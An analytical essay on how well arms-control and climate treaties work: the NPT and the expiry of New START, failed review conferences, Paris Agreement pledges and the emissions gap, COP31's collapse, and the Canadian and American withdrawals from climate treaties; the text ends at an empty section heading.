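New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and given each the right to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it could end without either of them withdrawing from it or breaching it.

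The five have three main replies:

- Article VI is a duty to negotiate, and a state can negotiate in good faith without reaching a deal.
- It binds all parties and links nuclear disarmament to disarmament in general, so progress depends on how safe the world is.
- American nuclear protection has kept allies such as Germany and Japan from wanting their own bombs. (Only the United States can make much of this one.)

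China adds that the two countries with the largest arsenals should go first.

The first reply is weaker than it looks. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, unanimously read Article VI as a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. The opinion was not binding, and nobody has managed to enforce it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. The court dismissed the case against Britain in 2016, ruling that the two countries had no legal dispute when it was filed. The judges split eight to eight, and the court's president broke the tie.

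The five nuclear-armed states inside the NPT benefit from other members' restraint, so they are defecting to the extent that they do not show restraint in return. That charge is hard to sustain against the United States and Russia between about 1987 and 2010, but it is much stronger now. In May 2026, diplomats were still arguing over whether to ask the two governments to begin negotiating a successor to New START. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its arsenal. But Article VI is vague enough that each of the five can claim to comply, and the shallow pledges of the Paris Agreement create the same problem.

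### Three failed Review Conferences

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and any one of them can block the final document. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft very early and then repeatedly weakened it. Geo News reports that negotiators removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea, and the direct call for talks on a successor to New START. On Iran, the draft kept only a statement that the country must never develop nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that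 language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. He notes that the 2015 conference broke down over a proposed meeting on the Middle East, the 2022 one over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and the 2026 one over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the latest failure on both the war with Iran and the five nuclear-weapon states' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

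Goodman is right about what caused the final collapse, but if the conference had avoided the Iranian question, it would have adopted a text with very little in it. Inter Press Service found that the final draft had weakened much of the language on the nuclear-weapon states' obligations, and even the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) called the document "modest". According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the failure to adopt it a tragedy.

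The treaty stays in force whether or not a conference succeeds, and no member has left over Article VI. The damage is more likely to appear when non-nuclear-weapon states are asked to accept new burdens. Brazil, for example, has tied its refusal of the Additional Protocol to the lack of progress on disarmament. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, an article on the treaty's prospects, lists fairness as one of four things the system needs to last, along with wide membership, adaptability and enforcement.

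### Nine armed states instead of twenty

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine, counting North Korea, and one other country built bombs and gave them up.

| State | First nuclear test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China | 1945–1964 | Recognised nuclear-weapon states |
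| Israel | None confirmed | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |
| South Africa | None confirmed | Gave up its bombs and joined in 1991 |

Kennedy was describing what would happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed, and he was promoting a test ban. His figures are a poor measure of what the NPT prevented, because nobody knows how accurate the forecast was.

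South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It made six bombs, took them apart around 1990, joined the NPT in July 1991 and admitted to the programme only in March 1993. Inspectors then examined its records and former weapons sites, and found no sign that its account of its nuclear material was incomplete. South Africa probably disarmed because the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the white minority government was preparing to give up power, rather than because of the treaty. But membership gave it a recognised way to prove that the bombs were gone.

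Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also joined as non-nuclear-weapon states in the 1990s, after agreeing to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

### The selection problem

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. The claim is true only if North Korea's early plutonium does not count. One would expect the same record even if the treaty had no effect, because states that did not want weapons were the most likely to join.

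Suppose that 90 states have no interest in the bomb and all of them join the treaty. Another 20 are interested, each with a 6% chance of pursuing a weapon in any given year, and half of those join. If membership changes nobody's behaviour, the average yearly chance is 0.6% among the 100 members and 6% among the ten outsiders. Members are on average a tenth as likely to pursue a weapon, even though joining had no effect.

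A second article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, describes three possible groups of members. Some governments never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure and were then blocked from building it. In the third group, a later government regretted its predecessor's signature but feared the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but every government has a reason to claim it never wanted a bomb, so the groups are hard to tell apart. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the NPT with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

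Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in a 2016 study, which CSIS describes. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, then used that estimate and other characteristics to match country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with similar ones outside it. They estimated that the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, nearly a sixfold difference.

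Matching can only correct for factors that researchers can measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, and calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. That is some reassurance, but the most obvious unmeasured factor, how badly a government secretly wants a bomb, could easily be large. The number of cases is also small, so the result can change if historians reclassify a few programmes. The study makes it more likely that the treaty has a real effect, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is sixfold.

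### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Selection effects make the treaty look more effective than it is, but *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that they make sanctions look less effective than they are. Governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions and never start a weapons programme. Those that start one anyway are isolated and have little to lose, so the sanctions that Washington imposes usually fail.

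Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. He used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. After that, sanctions did not stop programmes already under way, but they deterred states that depended on the United States from starting new ones. By Miller's rough count, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

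The timing suggests that the sanctions worked, but other things changed in the same years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was getting started, and West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) mostly accept that the sanctions worked, though one reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that their effect is difficult to separate from that of the new limits on supply. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. If Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow could have done the same for its own, and both would have lost influence over their allies. The two rivals therefore shared an interest in stopping any other country from getting the bomb.

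### How much credit the treaty deserves

Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 and worked towards a bomb anyway. American pressure ended that work in the 1970s and again in 1988. South Korea ratified in 1975, also under American pressure, while it had a weapons programme. In both cases the treaty alone was not enough, and it took pressure from a powerful ally with something to withhold to stop the weapons work.

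*The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) goes further and treats the NPT itself as largely a product of American power. It argues that US alliances, sanctions, technology exports and threats are much of the reason nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Alliances probably mattered most for countries like West Germany, which had a nuclear-armed enemy nearby and needed some protection other than nuclear weapons of their own.

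But pressure works better when a treaty supports it. Without the NPT, the United States would have had to explain to each country why that country in particular should not have a bomb, and inspectors would have had no general right to look for one. Robert Einhorn, a former American official quoted in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, credits the treaty together with export controls, IAEA monitoring and the threat of sanctions, which seems right. The treaty probably mattered most for the many states with a mild interest in the bomb, which mainly needed to know that their neighbours were not building one, while great-power pressure mattered most in the few hard cases. Nobody has found a convincing way to divide the credit more exactly.

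If the NPT's record depended on American pressure, that record may be too optimistic a guide to the future. Anderson and colleagues report that the United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China supplied 19. In 2014 Vietnam would give the United States only a non-binding statement that it did not intend to enrich uranium, because Russia and Japan were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms. By 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than it had in 2017, before American sanctions returned. A government that can buy its reactors and sell its oil elsewhere has less to fear from the United States, and the NPT's own penalties are no stronger than they were in 1970.

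## The Paris Agreement: pledges that fall short

Parties to the Paris Agreement, unlike members of the NPT, set their own targets. A government can therefore defect by promising very little and keeping its word, and several large emitters have done roughly that. Others have submitted plans late, or have policies too weak to meet them. On current policies, the world could warm by 2.8°C by 2100, against a treaty goal of well below 2°C. The 2.8°C estimate comes from the 2026 edition of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) *Emissions Gap Report*, as described in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

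### What a party must do, and what it need not

Most of the Paris Agreement's binding duties are procedural. Its negotiators left emissions targets non-binding partly because the binding targets in the earlier Kyoto Protocol had put off some governments.

| Action | Is it a duty? | Can the compliance committee open a case on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an NDC and renew it every five years | Yes | Yes, if the NDC is missing |
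| Report emissions and progress every two years | Yes, with flexibility for poorer countries | Yes, if the report is missing |
| Pursue domestic measures aimed at the target | Yes | No |
| Choose a target strong enough for the temperature goal | Disputed | No |
| Meet the target | No | No |

The fourth row is in dispute because of a July 2025 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The court found that governments have limited freedom to choose their targets. They must act with due diligence, and their NDCs, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The opinion isn't binding, though it may still matter in national courts. Its collective standard is hard to apply to a single country, because each government can blame the others for the shortfall.

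### Reports, a committee and a stocktake

The first two-yearly reports under Article 13 were due at the end of 2024. In *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, Elliott (2026) uses the reports from the G20 group of large economies to examine whether those countries are on track. Under the rules, the experts who review the reports may not judge whether a target is adequate. Like the IAEA's inspectors before 1991, they check only what a government has declared.

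The twelve-member Article 15 committee can open a case on its own initiative when a party fails to submit a required document or take part in the discussion of its progress. It can look into significant and persistent inconsistencies in a party's report only with that party's consent. It can offer advice, recommend an action plan or publish a finding of fact. So far its cases have concerned missing documents, and it has mostly handled them by writing to governments to ask for their reasons and tell them where to get help.

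The first global stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call for countries to transition away from fossil fuels. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who helped write the UNEP report, notes that only a few trends in renewable energy are on track to meet the stocktake's goals.

### Late plans

Most parties missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting their 2035 NDCs. By 30 September, 64 of the 195 parties at the time had submitted new plans, according to the UN climate secretariat. UNEP counted 60 that had submitted or announced plans with 2035 targets for cutting emissions, and these covered 63% of global emissions, according to NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). SDG Knowledge Hub's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025) records another 11 by 4 November. By the end of March 2026, 104 parties had submitted 2035 targets for cutting emissions,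 according to *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026) by PBL, the Dutch government's environmental research agency. By October 2026, about two thirds of all countries had submitted new plans.

A plan that arrives ten months late does little direct harm to the climate, but it harms the review, which is supposed to let governments see one another's offers in time to improve their own. The UN climate secretariat had to publish its synthesis of the new plans in October 2025 with most of them missing. *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035* (Aris, 2026) reports that the secretariat expected emissions in 2035 to be 10% below their 2019 level, whereas a 1.5°C path needed a 60% cut.

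### Broken promises or weak ones?

Global warming could exceed the Paris goal because governments miss their targets or because the targets are too weak. Two sets of projections help separate these causes. The *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) is by the Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project that rates national climate policies.

| Assumption | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
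|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also meet their long-term targets, such as net zero | 2.1°C | 1.9–2.1°C |

According to UNEP's figures, keeping every current NDC would lower warming in 2100 by only 0.2°C compared with current policies, leaving it 1.1°C above the 1.5°C goal. So if only NDCs count as promises, most of the shortfall comes from weak targets. If net-zero targets count too, the split is fairly even. About 0.7°C comes from promises that current policies would not deliver, and the other 0.6°C would remain even if every promise were kept. Counting net-zero targets is generous, because most of their dates are decades away and the ministers who announced them will have left office by then.

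Climate Action Tracker estimates that meeting all the 2030 and 2035 targets would lower warming by only 0.1°C compared with existing policy. When a country's target would allow more emissions than projected, the estimate uses the projection instead. Climate Action Tracker concludes that progress has essentially stalled for five years.

Weak targets also hide missed ones when countries' emissions are added together. If one country is on course to emit a billion tonnes less than its target allows and another a billion tonnes more, the total shows no gap. UNEP's 2025 report found a gap of 2 billion tonnes between the G20's policies and its 2030 targets, and of up to 4 billion after adjusting for countries that beat their targets, according to GreenTech Lead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025).

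Only six G20 members are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets with current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. None of them is usually considered a climate leader, and Rogelj explains that countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025), by NewClimate Institute, PBL and IIASA, covers a wider group of 25 major emitters. It found that fifteen are likely to meet their 2030 targets, but only six are likely to meet their 2035 targets. The newer targets may be harder, or governments may just have had less time to adopt policies for them.

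### A gap that shrank without progress

UNEP measures emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause similar warming. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. According to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), fully delivering the new NDCs would cut that total by 11–15% by 2035. The best remaining path back to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut, and staying below 2°C requires 24%.

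The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes for the 1.5°C path. It would have been 25 billion tonnes against the scenario that UNEP used a year earlier, so the smaller figure reflects a change of scenario rather than progress. The old scenario assumed that cuts had started in 2020. By 2026 it had become impossible, so UNEP replaced it with one in which cuts start in 2025 and warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C. The new path also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may not be feasible.

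UNEP had to update its scenario because the old path had become impossible to follow. But a benchmark that restarts from current emissions no longer counts past inaction against governments. A government that does nothing for five years is held to smaller cuts for those years, and steeper cuts are required later.

The gap between pledges and policies has also narrowed, but largely because UNEP changed its calculation after the United States left the agreement, replacing the US pledge with current US policies. Mail & Guardian notes that, apart from this change, countries have made little progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

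Apparent gains can also vanish quickly. In November 2025, António Guterres welcomed as progress a fall in projected warming from 2.6°C to 2.3°C, assuming governments carried out their plans (*With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy*, 2025). But UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) warned that the new plans had made little difference. A year later the projection was 2.6°C again. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions.

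### Which parties are free-riding?

Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, four times as much. Every country benefits from the cuts, including those whose emissions grew. But many of the 124 are poor and emit little per person, so rising emissions alone don't make a country a free-rider.

Identifying which countries' pledges fall short requires a rule for dividing up the effort, and the Paris Agreement has none. PBL tried several rules, some based on where cuts are cheapest and some on fairness. Of the fourteen G20 plans it examined, only five satisfied any of the rules for 1.5°C, though more were compatible with 2°C. Most of these governments therefore can't defend their plans as a fair share of the 1.5°C effort by picking whichever of these rules suits them best.

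### A target that India can meet by slowing down

India is the third-largest emitter. Its main target for 2035 is a 47% cut in emissions intensity from the 2005 level, according to Business Standard's *India likely to meet climate targets* (2026). Emissions intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per unit of economic output, so it can fall while total emissions rise.

India told the UN climate secretariat in 2024 that it had cut its emissions intensity by 36% between 2005 and 2020. At the same pace, intensity would fall by another 36% over the next fifteen years, to 41% of its 2005 level. That would be a total cut of 59%, while the target requires only 47%.

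To meet its pledge, India needs to cut its emissions per unit of GDP from 64% of the 2005 level in 2020 to 53% in 2035, a decline of about 1.3% a year. That is less than half its earlier pace of 2.9% a year. If its economy grew by 6% a year from 2020, its total emissions could nearly double by 2035 without breaking the pledge.

India's other headline target is similar. It wants about 60% of its generating capacity to be non-fossil by 2035, and had already passed 50% in 2025, five years ahead of schedule. The New Indian Express' *India's emissions remain low per capita despite economic growth, says UNEP* (2026) reports that India is the only G20 country with such targets whose 2035 target is not expected to bring emissions below its 2030 target.

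This makes the pledge shallow, but it does not make India a free-rider. India emits 3.1 tonnes per person a year, compared with 6.4 for the world and 17.6 for the United States. Its past improvements also took real effort, including a large expansion of solar power, and it may well do more than it has promised. A cautious government has good reason to promise less than it expects to deliver, because it will be criticized more for missing a hard target than for beating an easy one. But this leaves the other parties unable to tell from the pledge what India will do.

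### Does review change behaviour?

Supporters of pledge and review expect publicity to take the place of penalties. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2016 as *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*. They gave groups of volunteers real money, which each player could keep or contribute towards averting a loss for the whole group. Before contributing, each group set a collective target and each player announced a pledge, neither of which was binding. Some groups also had a review stage, in which players assessed one another.

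The review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had much less effect on how much money they contributed. If governments behave like these players, a stronger review would produce better-looking NDCs and wider gaps between pledges and policies.

Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, governments answer to voters. In survey experiments published in 2022, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz described to national samples of Americans situations in which other countries did or did not criticise the United States over its Paris commitments, and asked what their government should do. Foreign criticism increased support for keeping the commitments. The effect was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, and smaller when the government responded to the criticism.

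Criticism was also most effective against governments that had partly complied, and less effective against those that had done nothing or had met their commitments in full. The last result is a problem for the Paris Agreement, because a government can meet its commitments by making them weak enough.

In Sweden, Faradj Koliev, Douglas Page and Jonas Tallberg (2022) likewise found that international criticism reduced support for government policy, though criticism over human rights had a stronger effect than criticism over climate. Both studies measured opinions just after people had read the criticism. It is much less certain whether the effect lasts until an election or influences ministers at all. Together with the laboratory results, the two studies suggest that shaming has some influence on governments that care about their reputation for keeping promises, and that it works most easily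 on a government that promised a lot and delivered half of it.

### The case for the treaty

Almost every country has joined the Paris Agreement, and almost all of them have written climate plans, many for the first time. According to UNEP's *排出ギャップ報告書2025* (2025), the Japanese summary of its Emissions Gap Report, projected warming under current policies has fallen from just below 4°C when governments adopted the agreement to just below 3°C. UNEP credits the agreement with a pivotal role in this drop.

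National and EU law can also provide some of the enforcement that the treaty lacks. In 2021 the European Union made its goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 legally binding. In the same year, Germany's constitutional court ordered parliament to strengthen a climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court assessed the law against the Paris temperature goal, which the law itself had adopted. A German government that falls short can now be challenged in court as well as pressed by diplomats. This works only where courts are independent, and a parliament can usually weaken its own laws.

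Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher. That difference is a rough upper limit on what the Paris Agreement could have achieved so far, because the pandemic, slower growth in China and the falling cost of renewable energy also slowed emissions.

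Solar panels were getting cheaper long before 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. UNEP finds that solar and wind have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Governments rarely pledge more than optimists expect, so this suggests that something other than the pledges drove the growth. But technology and policy are hard to separate, because subsidies and targets created much of the market in which solar power became cheap. A government is also more willing to pay for subsidies if it thinks that others are moving in the same direction.

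As with the NPT, no one can observe what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. Cheap technology probably explains more of the change than the treaty does. The treaty's most plausible contribution is a common goal for governments, investors and courts to plan around, which could have some value even if Article 15 had never caused any party to meet a target.

### Why COP31 ended without an overarching decision

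The parties to the climate convention meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The 31st, held in Antalya under a Turkish and Australian presidency, closed on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main political text, the Antalya Pact. Hindustan Times' *No deal* calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. The conference ran more than 44 hours over time, the longest overrun in the talks' history.

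The dispute was over fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted stronger language on moving away from oil, gas and coal, while more than 130 countries wanted the text to restate the Dubai commitment. According to allAfrica, the first draft explicitly mentioned the transition, but later versions dropped it, and the last one recalled the Dubai agreement without naming fossil fuels. The European Union, Britain, Panama and others then rejected the text. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, objected that it "does not even mention fossil fuels".

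A few objectors could block the text because the parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule. The convention's draft rules of procedure contain one, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting in the 1990s. The parties decide by consensus instead, which in practice means that nobody formally objects when the conference president proposes a decision. Presidents have occasionally overruled a lone objector, as Mexico did with Bolivia in 2010, but no president could plausibly overrule the whole EU.

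Consensus usually favours the governments that want the least, because negotiators weaken the text until the most reluctant will accept it. In Antalya, they weakened it so much that the more ambitious side vetoed it. According to Down To Earth, the EU rejected the idea that consensus justifies a weak outcome.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. They also dispute that 130 countries supported a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels, since negotiating groups with more than 100 developing countries did not. Their account relies partly on unnamed sources. Both numbers could be nearly right if some countries favoured restating the Dubai language but not adding a roadmap, or if they disagreed with their own groups. More than one side blocked agreement. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected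 to a separate decision on cutting emissions, which also failed, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank cited by Down To Earth (2026).

The other main dispute was over money. In 2025, governments had promised that by 2035 they would triple the finance that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change, but in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline. Without one, the promise does not yet commit any government to a particular sum. New pledges to the Adaptation Fund came to about $50 million, or 4% of its target for 2026–2029.

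Ani Dasgupta, head of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, called the outcome a failure of political leadership rather than of the Paris Agreement, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*. The agreement did stay intact. It does not require an overarching decision, every party's duties under it are unchanged, and the conference adopted several narrower decisions. But the agreement depends on political pressure, and a joint statement by nearly all governments is one of the few ways to apply that pressure.

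Majority voting would have been of limited help. A two-thirds vote among nearly 200 parties takes about 130, so the coalition said to support the fossil fuel language would have had barely enough votes. Even if the language had passed, Saudi Arabia would still have written its own NDC. Voting would matter more for the rules that make pledges comparable, but the parties at Antalya also failed to agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain. They postponed the guidance until the next conference, in Ethiopia in 2027, along with an agenda item on how the talks make decisions, on which they had also failed to reach consensus.

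## Leaving the climate treaties: the United States and Canada

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set a penalty for missing a target, but its successor, the Paris Agreement, does not. Canada was missing its Kyoto target and avoided the penalty by leaving in December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended. The United States never ratified Kyoto. It has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice, and it is due to leave the 1992 climate convention in February 2027. No country besides these two has left any of the three treaties.

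### Kyoto's penalty

The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country that ratified it a binding cap on its emissions for 2008–2012. A country that stayed below its cap could sell its spare allowances to one that did not. Developing countries, including China and India, had no caps.

The United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) describes the consequences for a country that exceeded its cap. A ten-member enforcement branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from the country's next cap for every excess tonne. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it could not sell allowances in the meantime. A country that was 100 million tonnes over would have its next cap cut by 130 million tonnes. If the debt ran for five years, the extra 30% would be equivalent to an interest rate of about 5.4% a year.

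The penalty was weak because the debt reduced a future cap, which the debtor first had to accept. If a government refused a cap for the next period, there was nothing to deduct the debt from, and if it accepted one, it could bargain for a looser cap. The penalty's legal force was also doubtful. Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences, but the parties adopted the procedures by ordinary decision and never agreed on an amendment.

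### How Canada got out

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level over 2008–2012, but by 2009 they were about 17% above that level. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada was leaving. The protocol required a year's notice, which Canada gave on 15 December, so its membership ended 16 days before the 2008–2012 period did.

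The Kyoto Protocol's compliance procedures contain no fine, but Kent claimed that leaving saved Canada $14 billion in penalties, according to Maclean's. China Daily (2011) also reported that Canada would have been legally bound to pay if it had missed the end-of-year deadline. The $14 billion appears to be what Canada would have spent on other countries' allowances to meet its cap. Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) reports that Canada, Japan and Russia had already refused a second cap, so if Canada had stayed in, it would probably have faced little more than a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

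Kent's better argument was that Kyoto "will not work" because it did not commit the United States or China to any cuts (IISD, 2011). The United States' refusal to ratify and China's exemption had given Canada a respectable reason to leave. In July 2012 a Canadian court ruled that the cabinet could withdraw without asking Parliament (JURIST, *Canada court finds decision to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol legal*, 2012).

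The countries that kept their Kyoto caps until the end of 2012 all met them, though nine had to buy allowances or credits abroad. This record is weaker evidence for binding targets than it seems. The United States and Canada, which would have had the most trouble meeting their caps, had already left, and the collapse of Soviet-era industry had put several other countries far below their caps before the protocol existed.

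### What Paris took from Kyoto

In July 1997 the US Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries. President Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement therefore wanted an agreement that every country would join and that an American president could accept without the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Non-binding targets served both purposes. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quotes Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, who explains that Barack Obama considered Senate approval unnecessary because the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should"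 in the sentence on rich countries' emission cuts.

This got the United States in, but when one president can join an agreement alone, the next can leave it the same way. Binding targets might not have kept the country in either. *What Does Canada's Withdrawal From Kyoto Protocol Mean?* (Vaughan, 2011) concludes that a legally binding deal does not stop countries from leaving. Canada's case supports a narrower point, that binding targets do not keep a country in when it is free to leave and the penalty is weak.

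### Article 28 and the American exits

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a party may not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect for it. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice, or later if the party prefers. Leaving the climate convention counts as leaving the Paris Agreement too.

| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
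| Exit took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Notice of return | 20 January 2021 | None by early December 2026 |
| Return took effect | 19 February 2021 | – |
| Time outside | 107 days | More than ten months so far |

21st Century Chronicle gives the dates of the first exit and return, and the official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), gives the dates of the second exit.

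The delay worked about as well as it could the first time the United States withdrew. The agreement took effect four days before Donald Trump won the 2016 election, so the earliest exit date was the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. The United States was outside the agreement for only the last eleven weeks of his term and the first month of Joe Biden's.

The United States was still a member in little more than name. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would stop carrying out its climate plan, and nothing in Article 28 could prevent that. A waiting period only preserves membership, and membership in the Paris Agreement requires little beyond paperwork.

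The second time the United States withdrew, the three-year lock had no effect. It restarted when the country rejoined in February 2021 and ran out in February 2024, while Biden was still president. If a president rejoins on taking office, the lock will expire during that president's term, and the successor can give notice on the first day. Keeping the United States in until the end of the next president's term would have required a lock of about seven years, and that president could still have ignored the target.

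Climate targets also outlast governments. In its last weeks, the Biden administration pledged to cut emissions to 61–66% below their 2005 level by 2035. At least two more presidential elections will take place before then. If each is a coin toss between a party that supports the target and one that opposes it, the supporters have a one in four chance of winning both. Other governments will therefore discount an American pledge, even if the president who makes it is sincere. Resources, the magazine of an American research institute, predicts that the uncertainty will persist for the foreseeable future. The Iran deal, which one president made and the next abandoned, had the same problem.

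A stricter exit clause might have kept Obama from joining the Paris Agreement. Agreements that are hard to leave are also usually hard to re-enter, whereas Biden was able to rejoin this one in 30 days without a vote.

### Leaving the parent convention

Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the notice dates from 27 February 2026 and takes effect on 27 February 2027. Until then, the United States remains a party. In November 2026 eighteen members of the House of Representatives travelled to the climate talks in Antalya to press for renewed cooperation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) notes that their visit did not change the country's status.

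Leaving the convention matters mostly because it complicates a return to the Paris Agreement. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that needs a new Senate vote.

- Jean Galbraith of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands. A president could then rejoin the convention in 90 days and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that.
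- Oona Hathaway of Yale agrees and cites precedents. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO twice, and each time a later president rejoined without asking Congress.
- Joanna Depledge, a historian of the climate talks at Cambridge, thinks the Senate would have to vote again, and that there is therefore "no way back now".

Gerrard notes that no court has tested the first view. It seems stronger, since nobody has pointed to anything that cancelled the Senate's consent. But a president who relied on it would probably face a lawsuit, and the legal doubt would give other governments another reason to distrust a US return. If Depledge is right, rejoining after one president's withdrawal would take the votes of 67 senators.

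It is also unclear whether a president, acting alone, may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 1979. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator and one of the main legal architects of the Paris Agreement, says that presidents have withdrawn from treaties this way and that most lawyers accept the practice.

### Did other countries follow?

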